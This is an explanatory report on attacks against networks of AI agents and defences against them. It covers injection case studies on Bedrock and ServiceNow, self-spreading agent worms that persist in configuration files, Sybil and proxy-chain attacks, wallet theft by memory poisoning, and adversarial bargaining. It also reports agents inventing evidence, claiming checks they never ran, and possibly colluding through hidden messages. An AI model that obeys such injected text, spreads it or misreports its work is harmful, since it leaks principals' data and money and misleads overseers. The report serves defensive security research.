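
### Amazon Bedrock and ServiceNow

In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Unit 42 attacked Amazon's sample energy adviser, an application with a supervisor and three specialist agents. It was built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building and running agents. The attacker was a legitimate user typing into the chatbot, so this was direct injection.

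The researchers worked out how the application routed requests and what its specialist agents did, then got the supervisor to forward their text to the specialist they chose. They obtained descriptions of the agents' instructions and tools. They also made the solar panel agent file a fraudulent support ticket asking for a refund and free credits.

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Two available protections were off during the tests: a step that screens requests before they reach the agents, and a guardrail that detects prompt attacks. Turning on the guardrail stopped all of the attacks. The platform's safety against them therefore depended on a setting the customer controls, and a security review of Bedrock alone would not have found the problem.

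The result is weaker evidence that the guardrail is enough, because the researchers had designed their attacks for a system without it. The guardrail is a filter, and Nasr and colleagues found that filters that stop fixed attacks often fail once an attacker adapts to them.

Now Assist, the AI product of the business software company ServiceNow, lets agents find and recruit one another. AppOmni, a company that sells monitoring for such systems, found that an attacker could exploit this even with ServiceNow's injection protection on. In the test, a user with few permissions put a prompt injection in a support ticket, and an administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could do little more than read tickets, but it recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket.

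By default, Now Assist grouped agents deployed to the same channel into one team and let them discover each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behaviour and updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, described it to The Hacker News (2025) as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring approval for powerful tools.

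Together, the two cases suggest that which agents can call each other matters more than which filter is used. If an agent that reads tickets can't call one that edits records, an injection that gets past the filter can do much less harm. Customers may not know they have made this choice, because they made it by accepting the default settings.

### Reports about untrusted content

Protecting each agent separately leaves the system vulnerable, even with a defence as strict as CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2 under CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans because their planning models never received the database's contents.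 But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added the email to its plan.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering". When each agent in their benchmark had its own CaMeL, every attack that still succeeded worked this way. They had switched off CaMeL's rules about who may receive data, but rules that depend on labels might have failed anyway, since an ordinary message between agents carries no labels. The same protection blocked Naik and colleagues' attack in all five trials, because that attack has to hijack the database agent first.

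Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by splitting each message into instructions, which can't include anything that came from a tool, and data, which the receiving agent can use but its planning model can't read. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. Splitting the messages lowered the completion rate on professional tasks by only about three percentage points on average, beyond the loss from CaMeL itself. The guarantee covers systems in which each agent receives instructions from a single parent, and it assumes that the software tracks every dependency, which the current version doesn't fully do.

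Labels spread between agents as well as within a single agent. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without running any language models. Layouts that sent all messages through a central orchestrator spread a "sensitive" label further, because the orchestrator passed it on to agents that didn't need the data. Direct links between all the agents avoided this extra spread, but 20 agents need 190 such links, and somebody has to monitor them. Confining sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No layout removed the problem entirely, so multi-agent systems need exceptions to the labels too.

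Deployed products can use a looser version of the idea. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a task before the main agent hands it to a subagent, because the subagent will treat the task as a request from its user. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If something looks wrong, the main agent receives the results with a warning attached. This avoids discarding useful results over a false alarm, but the main agent must decide how much the warning matters.

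Peters-Gill and colleagues state the principle behind all of these designs: "crossing an agent boundary should not implicitly upgrade the trust status of information." A company may have good reason to trust its file reader to report accurately, but an accurate report of a stranger's text is no more trustworthy than the text itself. If the file reader reports that a file must be run before anyone can read it, the orchestrator should have no more power to act on that claim than if the stranger had sent it directly.

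## Attacks that spread or coordinate across agents with different owners

A company that runs every agent in a system can decide which ones can call each other. Nobody has that control when agents with different owners interact in a group chat, by email or on a shared platform. Each owner can restrict only their own agent, and each agent can read only the messages it receives.

An attacker can use an agent worm, which spreads through honest agents, or a Sybil attack, which uses several agents of the attacker's own. Agents might also collude without an outside attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) warns that they could hide messages to each other in innocent-looking text, or divide up an attack so that each agent's part looks harmless. There is little evidence of such collusion in deployed systems, although *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two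 months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents that appear to have coordinated with each other. Researchers have much more direct evidence about worms and Sybil attacks.

### Early worms

The first agent worms appeared in research papers in 2024. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises two of them. Morris II was an email that made each assistant retrieving it leak data and forward the email to the next assistant. Agent Smith was a simulation of up to a million agents, where an image in one agent's memory spread to almost all the others as the agents talked in pairs.

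In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested how much an attacker gains when injected text copies itself. They built chains of agents in which the first read a document and the rest refined its output. One version of the injected text made each agent repeat the whole text to the next, while the other only planted an instruction for the next agent. When agents could see only part of the earlier conversation, the non-copying version had difficulty spreading past the second agent, but the self-copying version could reach the rest of the chain.

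When every agent could see the whole conversation, copying mattered less. It raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o, though it roughly tripled the rate with GPT-3.5. In longer chains where the goal was to steal data, copying slightly lowered the success rate, probably because each agent had to reproduce the text as well as do its part of the theft.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns whose residents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 20 in the next smallest after 6.3. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so even an infection that spread in every conversation would need at least four turns to reach 10 agents and five to reach 20.

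That speed depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent recalled only three at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The infection spread to every agent when the injected text also inflated its own importance rating, but otherwise it soon died out because agents stopped recalling the text.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attack, but GPT-3.5 often failed to copy the text correctly or did nothing. A weak model can fail to spread an attack because it is bad at following instructions. Both models are now old, so these experiments are more useful for showing what a worm needs to spread than for estimating how often one would work today.

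### A worm among OpenClaw agents

Many personal agents now have files that the harness loads into every session, which the simulated residents lacked. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, which has more than 40,000 active instances. The agents ran on an isolated network and talked through a simulated group chat.

An infected agent suggests a change to another agent's configuration, as though helping a new group member get set up. If the second agent agrees, it saves the attacker's instructions in a file that OpenClaw loads at every restart. From then on, it carries out the attacker's task when it starts and passes the instructions on when it talks to other agents. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the instructions, ran the task after a restart and then passed the instructions on.

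The worm exploits the fact that agents accept setup advice from other members of their group. The advice appears to come from a helpful peer, and the new agent has no way to detect that someone else wrote it. After a restart, the agent can't even link the advice to the peer, because the file that holds the instructions doesn't record where each one came from.

Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 40% for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. The infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. On the first attempt alone, the success rate for Kimi-K2.5 was 22%.

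Attack success depended as much on the route as on the model. Attacks succeeded 82% of the time when the infected agent recommended a skill, an add-on from OpenClaw's community marketplace, compared with 55% for instructions in a chat message and 51% for a link to a web page. Skills normally come with setup steps, so installing one usually involves following a stranger's instructions.

The researchers also let the worm spread for up to five hops, or transfers from one agent to another. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops, those that used web pages 4.1, and those that relied on chat messages 3.0. The chat chains were shorter because each agent rewrote the text and made it vaguer and less authoritative. Paraphrasing helped the attacker in Naik and colleagues' experiment by hiding the purpose of a single request, but a worm can keep spreading only if the rewritten text still tells the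 next agent to pass it on.

In 90 tests of five restarts each, no agent removed the instructions on its own. Some agents refused to run the attacker's task but still passed the instructions on. An owner who checked only for harmful commands would think such an agent was safe.

### Estimating the size of an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues used a standard model of epidemics to estimate how far the worm could spread. Suppose an infected agent meets *k* others in each round and infects each with probability *s*, while owners clean up a share *c* of infected agents per round. A cleaned agent can catch the worm again. The share of infected agents then settles at:

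1 − γ/β, where β = ln(1 + *ks*) and γ = −ln(1 − *c*)

If γ is at least as large as β, the worm dies out. For Kimi-K2.5, with *s* = 0.40 and five contacts per round, 95% of agents end up infected if owners clean up 5% per round, and 37% do even if owners clean up half per round.

These are closer to worst-case figures than forecasts. In the model, all agents mix evenly, use default settings and are as easy to infect as those in the laboratory. The researchers expect slower spread in real group chats, where other messages compete for the agent's attention and people may notice strange requests. The formula is more useful for showing why persistence matters. An infected agent that nobody cleans up can keep infecting others indefinitely, so a worm doesn't need a high success rate at each meeting to spread.

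An adapted version of the OpenClaw worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separate framework, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes's scanner blocked the original versions every time but let the adapted ones through. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) report that another worm spread across three frameworks in a testbed without being adapted to each one. They withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on repairs, and described how readily agents complied only as "high" or "lower", so their worm is hard to compare with the one on OpenClaw.

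None of the five models in the OpenClaw trials came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Leading closed models may resist better, but some evidence suggests they are not immune. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its internal red-teaming system had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The agents did this in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them.

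### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a less controlled setting. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and shared Discord servers with people and other agents. Four of the agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own an agent called Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. Ash followed these rules by trying to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people the document listed as banned. Without being asked, it sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the document was for.

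The attack exploited Ash's tendency to follow shared rules and explain them to others. Jarvis saw a document that a peer recommended, but couldn't see that an outsider controlled it. This gave the attacker a way to reach a second agent without contacting it. Shapira and colleagues don't describe Jarvis obeying the rules, so the attack was not a complete worm.

In another case, after the two weeks, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told Ash that a fictitious person was dangerous. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and several of them wrote to the researcher about it. The contacts could see that the message came from Ash, but not who had told Ash to send it.

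The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused to broadcast a message designed to make other agents leak data and spread false information, even after the researcher encoded the message and then put similar instructions in an image. These are individual cases, and the researchers didn't record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from them. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because OpenClaw's scheduling software kept failing, so the exercise provides little evidence about how fast an attack would spread among agents that act on their own all day.

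### Microsoft's worm

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes a larger exercise that came closer to that situation, with attacks on a live internal platform of more than 100 agents, each working for a person. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a public forum, sent private messages, traded goods and paid each other. They had been interacting for weeks and ran on a mix of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models.

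The platform already had some safeguards. Agents could vote each other's posts and comments up or down, and a low score restricted access to some tools. The platform also limited tool use and made each agent wait 30 minutes between posts.

The researchers started the worm by sending one agent a message disguised as a game. The message contained instructions to send back the agent's principal's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The worm used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

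The worm exploited agents' ordinary habit of doing what a peer asks and forwarding messages. Each agent saw one request from a peer, so it couldn't tell how many others had already sent their data. Each agent also chose the next victim itself, one at a time, which made the path unpredictable. An agent could in principle have recognised the message when it came round again, but this evidently didn't stop the loop.

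### A false accusation with 299 comments

In a second attack, the researchers got one reputable agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They nudged a few more agents to vote for the post and add supporting comments. Others then joined in without prompting, and some invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions".

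The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that had posted the warning wrote 108, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. The 30-minute wait between posts did not stop one agent from prolonging the discussion with comments. One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt", and its comment received more downvotes than upvotes.

This attack exploited the tendency to trust a popular post from a reputable source, which is often reasonable. An agent reading the post could see the poster's reputation and many apparent witnesses, but not that the poster was repeating someone else's claim or that the early support was arranged. The poster's principal had not approved the accusation. The attacker never posted anything, so the attacker's reputation was never at risk.

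### Sybil accounts that vouch for each other

A cautious agent might check an unusual request with someone else before acting on it. Microsoft's researchers exploited this by registering three agents with official-sounding names through the normal sign-up. Each contacted the victim about the same fictitious audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it, so a victim that checked with either of them was asking the attacker.

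Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose any one stranger has a 10% chance of lying. If three strangers decide independently, the chance that all three are lying is 0.1%, but if one person runs all three accounts, the chance is still 10%. The victim saw three names and three differently worded messages, and nothing in them showed that the accounts had the same owner.

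Many agents complied. One named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and gave summaries, times and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, which could affect everything it did later. A third said it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs had no record of it.

Some agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", and another described the attack as "social engineering by consensus". Microsoft Research doesn't say how many agents complied and how many refused, or whether the newer models did better.

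### A proxy that rewrites the question

The last attack targeted an agent that held its principal's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The attacker never wrote to the target, but told a second agent that it was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup and report back.

The second agent turned this short instruction into a friendly questionnaire. Within five messages, the target had disclosed all four kinds of information, and the second agent passed them to the attacker. Other agents on the platform also forwarded false security alerts to their human principals, so the attacker reached people it had never contacted.

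The proxy chain exploited an agent's tendency to help a new colleague. The target received questions from a real agent that had an innocent reason for asking. That agent, the proxy, was carrying out what looked like a helpful task and had no information that the attacker wanted the answers for another purpose. Neither agent had both of the conversations an investigator would need to connect the attacker to the target.

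However, an agent can refuse a request without knowing who is behind it. The attack would have failed if the target had refused to give medical information to any peer. Microsoft Research states that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce these attacks, which is true of the pile-on because it needed many agents. But a tester could learn much of what matters from how a single agent replies to the worm's message, or to a tester posing as a colleague and asking about its principal's health.

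### Agents that warned each other

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more cautious as the attacks went on. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its standing instructions contained only a general rule to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents, including some that hadn't faced the earlier attacks, later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

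The two Claude agents in *Agents of Chaos* had a similar exchange. A researcher asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. They later discussed the requests in a shared channel, without being told to. Doug warned that the requests followed a pattern, and they agreed to be more careful.

These cases suggest that safer behaviour can spread in the same way as an attack, but the evidence that it made either group safer is weak. Microsoft did not compare its platform with a similar one that lacked the manifesto, or publish success rates from before and after. Agents may have refused later attacks partly because they remembered earlier ones, or because the researchers chose different targets.

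Warnings can also mislead. Shapira and colleagues saw how readily agents shared judgements about people, and based their false accusation on Doug's warning to Mira. Microsoft's pile-on also began as a warning. Agents have to trust some warnings to learn from each other, but trusting all of them makes the agents easy to turn against somebody.

In another case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking that same Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true, so a real owner who had lost the account would have had no way to convince them. They then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation.

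### Hop limits, rate limits and quarantine

Microsoft proposes several ways to slow attacks across a network. A hop limit would stop a message after a certain number of transfers, a rate limit would restrict how often an agent can send messages, and quarantine would isolate agents or messages that seem to be spreading an attack. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also recommends limiting how many recipients an agent can message at once.

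The only direct evidence on action limits comes from the worm, which stopped when the agents reached theirs. By then it had taken data from all six agents, so the limits were too loose to protect them. Nobody repeated the attack with tighter limits to measure how many agents they would protect or how much useful work they would block.

The epidemic model gives a rough idea of how tight rate limits would have to be. The worm dies out if *ks* is below *c*/(1 − *c*). At the average success rate of 63%, if owners clean up half of the infected agents per round, each agent could meet up to about 1.6 others per round. If owners clean up only 5%, the limit falls to about one meeting every 12 rounds, which would make most shared platforms useless. Rate limits therefore need to come with a quick way to find and clean infected agents.

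A hop limit also depends on an accurate count. Microsoft's proxy agent wrote a new message instead of forwarding the old one, and the OpenClaw worm waits in a file until the next session. In both cases, a counter attached to the original message would probably restart at zero. The platform would have to track which message or file led to which, a much harder task.

### Warnings and labels in the prompt

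An owner can add warnings to an agent's standing instructions without changing the software. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules from the OpenClaw community. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55% across four models. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and adding explicit rules against changing its own configuration lowered it to 37%. The rules and the attacker's instructions could end up in the same file, and the model sometimes followed the attacker's because they were more specific.

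*Mind Viruses* (2026) found a much larger effect from one short paragraph that warned agents about self-spreading ideas and told them not to comply with requests to pass something on. In the experiment, this paragraph completely stopped the self-spreading requests for action. The researchers then ran an automated search for versions of the requests that could get around the warning. The search had access to full records of the agents' conversations and tried more than 150 versions over 15 rounds, but none spread beyond one hop.

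The two experiments used different attacks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The warning in *Mind Viruses* tells the agent to look for self-replication, which every worm needs, while the OpenClaw rules concern trust and configuration files. That warning is worth testing against the OpenClaw worm. But 150 attempts is a small search, and Nasr and colleagues used stronger attacks to break many defences that had looked nearly perfect. The warning also wouldn't help against a proxy chain, because nothing in it replicates.

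Lee and Tiwari labelled each agent's messages to show that they came from an agent and not from the user. The labels greatly reduced infection when combined with other defences, but were not enough alone. Microsoft similarly recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted. OpenAI plans to train future models against self-replication, according to Cross, but no results are available yet.

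### Keeping injected text out of permanent files

OpenClaw has settings that restrict an agent regardless of what its model outputs. One limits the commands the agent can run, and another runs its tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system whose changes disappear when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues measured each stage of the infection with these settings on.

| Setting | Agent saved the instructions | Attacker's task ran | Agent passed the instructions on |
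|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the test tasks but hardly affected the worm's spread. The sandbox stopped the worm because no change to the configuration file survived. This result is the best evidence for any remedy against worms. However, the sandbox presumably also discards changes the owner wants to keep, and it wouldn't have stopped Microsoft's worm from moving between agents in a single session.

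The researchers found neither setting in 14 active deployments or 36 backups of real configurations on GitHub. People who publish their configuration files may not be typical, but 29 of the 36 configurations required a login to reach the agent, so their owners had thought about security. A login keeps strangers from controlling the agent directly, but it doesn't stop the worm, which arrives in a message that the agent is supposed to read.

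Zha and Wang propose a less drastic rule. Their software labels files that contain outside text and stops an agent from reading them back into its prompt while the agent can still take high-risk actions. They prove that if the software enforces this rule and keeps the labels correct, no worm can save text, read it back and then take a high-risk action. The software blocked every attack they demonstrated.

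### Logs and identity checks

Microsoft proposes monitoring the network for unusual patterns and keeping provenance logs, which record which agent sent what to whom and what prompted it. In the proxy attack, a log could have connected the attacker's request to the medical questions a few messages later. Microsoft has not tested whether anyone would have noticed in time, and five messages leave little time. A single platform can record all of its own traffic, but if the same attack moved from email to Discord to another company's agent, no operator would have the whole record.

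*Agents of Chaos* provides some evidence on identity checks. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the name of the owner of an agent called Ash, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. A check in the harness would be stronger, since it wouldn't rely on the model to compare the IDs.

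To stop Sybil attacks, the platform has to know which accounts belong to the same person, and agents have to count those accounts as one source. Confirming that each account is genuine isn't enough. Making registration slower or more expensive would also make these attacks harder. Microsoft recommends "Sybil resistance and independence checks" but hasn't reported testing either. Neither would have stopped the proxy chain, because both the proxy and the target were real agents with real owners.

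Owners can protect private data without waiting for the platform. The agents in Microsoft's worm and proxy attacks had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, messages from strangers, and a way to send messages out. Keeping wallet and medical data away from any agent that talks to strangers would have prevented both thefts. This wouldn't have helped the agent accused of suspicious behaviour, whose reputation depended on what 42 other agents wrote in public.

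## Taking money and paid resources through agents

Microsoft's worm cost its victims money as well as data, because their principals paid for the model calls that kept it moving. This is a small example of economic exfiltration. An attacker can do it by four routes:

- getting the agent to send funds
- steering the agent into a bad purchase or bargain
- using up the agent's paid computing budget
- using the agent's inherited authority to reach a payment system

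A safeguard against one way of taking money or resources often doesn't prevent the others. For example, a limit on payments doesn't reduce a computing bill, and a list of approved shops doesn't stop one of those shops from overcharging.

### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

An agent that can pay people has a tool that takes a recipient and an amount. An attacker who changes either one can steal from a payment the user requested. Cryptocurrency makes this worse because anyone who can use a wallet's private key, a secret number, can sign transfers from that wallet. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, and usually no bank can reverse it.

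Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, used a false memory to redirect such a payment. They attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade and transfer cryptocurrency. Its agents can talk to people on several platforms while drawing on one shared memory. The researchers planted text in that memory through one platform, and when a user on another platform later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address. Asking the user to confirm that they wanted a transfer would not have caught the attack, because they did want one, so the check has to cover the recipient too.

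It is harder to say how often this happens outside the laboratory, because a wallet agent can also lose money for ordinary reasons. In March 2025, aixbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X, sent away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its maintainer said an intruder had broken into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two replies there, although the transfer had looked like the result of a manipulative message. If so, the intruder didn't have to fool the model, and better resistance to injection would not have prevented the loss.

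The best-known case of text alone emptying an agent's wallet was a game in November 2024. Players paid to send messages to an agent called Freysa, which was instructed never to release its funds, and the 482nd message got it to transfer about $47,000. The organisers had consented to this direct injection, so the case shows that the attack can work but is little evidence of how often criminals succeed. The OECD has recorded fraudulent payments triggered by hidden web text, which are closer to real theft.

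### Losing money without an injected instruction

A dishonest seller may be able to manipulate a buyer's agent without giving it any instructions. The agent has to read what sellers write, and its principal wants it to take true claims into account. For example, the agent should hurry if only two items are left, so a seller could rush it by falsely claiming that. A filter that looks for commands would find none in the claim. The payment would also look legitimate, because it goes to the seller the agent chose and is for an amount the agent may spend.

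An agent's bias could make a customer overpay even if every seller is honest. In November 2025, Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, compare their offers and pay. The models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a better offer. A business that noticed this bias could profit from it just by answering quickly.

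Microsoft also let some of the businesses cheat, including by prompt injection. According to Microsoft's follow-up, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were significantly vulnerable to injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. The follow-up describes the three vulnerable models as "smaller", but GPT-4o was also much older than Sonnet 4.5 and came from a different company. The gap could therefore reflect training as much as size, as Dziemian and colleagues suspected of the differences in their competition.

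To test whether a strong model solves the problem, the follow-up removed injection from the attack and left only the bargaining.

### Strange arguments about coffee beans

Huang and colleagues reduced the market to one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off, and either agent can walk away. The researchers counted a loss only when an agent accepted a deal worse than walking away, such as a seller taking less than $4 a bean.

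When GPT-5.1 played both buyer and seller for 1,000 rounds with no special tactics, every deal fell in the range that benefits both. The researchers then gave the buyer tactics from a pool of about 30,000, which a language model had created by reading 2,500 Wikipedia articles and turning each into about a dozen ways to bargain. Many of the tactics were absurd. One buyer cited an imaginary treaty that capped the price of coffee, and another claimed that a mathematical property of its payment software prevented it from offering more.

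Sellers running Gemini 2.5 Flash took a loss in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5.1 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues observed that the models handled familiar tactics well, such as an extreme opening offer or an appeal to authority. They suggest that strange tactics worked because safety training concentrates on tricks that fool people, so a model with no learned response to an odd claim tries to be helpful and engages with it.

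That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The researchers also write that the tactics "reliably" succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a loss rate of one in 200 for GPT-5.1. But the rate leaves out deals that were merely poor, so a seller who accepted $4.10 for every bean would count as having lost nothing. The rate is also an average, so a few tactics could work often even if thousands never do, and a buyer who found an effective one could keep using it.

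People outside research also try such attacks. Huang and colleagues mention journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* who asked an AI agent running a vending machine for free snacks for a company event, told it they needed a PlayStation for marketing, and showed it forged official documents. The agent gave away snacks and accepted deals at a loss.

### An attacker rewarded only by profit

The coffee-bean tactics were not designed for a particular seller. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that adapts to its target and is built only to make money from it.

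The attacker is a language model with a prompt that sets out its strategy. A program writes several variations of the prompt, tests each in a number of games against the target, and keeps the ones that earn the most. It then varies those and repeats the process. The attacker gets no list of known attacks, and no judge decides whether a message is deceptive. The program selects prompts only by how much they earn, so it would keep honest bargaining if that earned the most.

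In one of the four games, two players divide 100 units. Taking part costs each player 30, so a deal leaves 40 units of profit to share, or 20 each if they split it evenly. If they don't agree, both get zero. The table shows each model's average profits over 20 games. The last column shows the target's profit after the researchers added defensive rules to its prompt.

| Target model | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after the search | Target's profit after the search | Target's profit with added rules |
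|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, each attacker got roughly half the profit. Afterwards, every target lost money on average, although each could have broken even by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B paid 30 to take part and typically received 5 of the 100 units.

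Attackers made the least average profit against GPT-5.2, apparently because it refused deals more often than the other models. The two players' profits must add up to 40 whenever they reach a deal, but for GPT-5.2 the averages add up to 26. This suggests that it walked away from about seven of its 20 games and lost about 20 units per game in the other 13. When it did make a deal, it did worse than three of the other five models.

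In the coffee-bean experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.1 took a loss in only 0.5% of interactions. The games and models differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the attack methods may explain part of the gap. The coffee-bean attacker drew on a general pool of tactics, while the other searched for tactics that worked on its target model. Nasr and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they attacked published defences with adaptive methods.

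Wang and colleagues report that the attacker relied mostly on negotiating tactics, such as false urgency and invented constraints, and not on prompt injection. Their examples make that distinction less clear. In three of the four they print, the attacker presents its message as an official notice about how the game works, and in one of these it tells the target to disregard its earlier ideas about price. That is very close to presenting text as having more authority than it does. In the fourth, the attacker gives a false formula for calculating profit, which would be hard to call an injection.

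Each target model wrote its own added rules by reading the games in which it did worst and summarising its mistakes in a short list of notes. The researchers put these notes at the start of its prompt, which turned every average loss in the table into a small profit. The targets still earned far less than the 20 units an even split would give them, and the test used the same attacker that had produced the games. Wang and colleagues mention early evidence that the rules also worked against a new search in most settings, though some cases needed further rounds.

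### Running up the computing bill

An agent can also cost its principal money without buying anything. Most companies pay for a model by the token, and the harness resends the whole prompt at every round, so a long task costs much more than several short ones. If the first prompt has *b* tokens and each round adds *a* tokens, the model reads this many tokens over *n* rounds:

*nb* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

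If an agent's first prompt is 10,000 tokens and each later prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, the agent reads 190,000 tokens over ten rounds and 10.9 million over 100 rounds. That is 57 times as much text for ten times as many rounds. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the cost rises from just under a dollar to about $55. Real bills usually grow more slowly, because developers often get a discount on text the model has recently read and a harness may shorten a long conversation.

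Security engineers call an attack on this budget "denial of wallet", after denial of service, in which an attacker floods a website with requests until it stops working. The attacker only has to keep the agent busy. The never-ending web page that Google found was an attempt to do this, and Microsoft's worm had the same effect. The attack requires only one of the three properties in Willison's trifecta, exposure to untrusted text.

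Someone who gets a shop's service agent to write their software, or who steals an access key and runs their own jobs on the owner's account, takes computing time they can use. Someone who traps an agent in a loop only wastes that time, and may gain nothing beyond annoying a competitor. Wang and colleagues list costly calls to paid services as a future use of their method, but a search that rewards only the attacker's profit would miss this kind of sabotage. To find it, a tester would have to reward the attacker for the victim's costs instead.

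### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, worth $6.34 billion according to *Binance attackers used fake job interviews to pull off $6.3 billion crypto* (Moon, 2026). This is the largest theft in which a company's own AI tool played a part, and also the hardest to classify. Binance published an incident report on 3 November, which *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes in detail.

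The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident said an advertisement had pushed the malicious version above the real one in search results. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

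In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a company that didn't exist and held several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. They then asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. One of the two was the engineer from June, who by then had a new computer and new credentials. Nine days later, the attackers used the other developer's computer and credentials stolen from the June engineer to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

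They moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets in four minutes, then moved bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Binance suspended withdrawals, but that alone didn't stop every unauthorised transfer, and its staff had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' access. The last transfer took place nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance has promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

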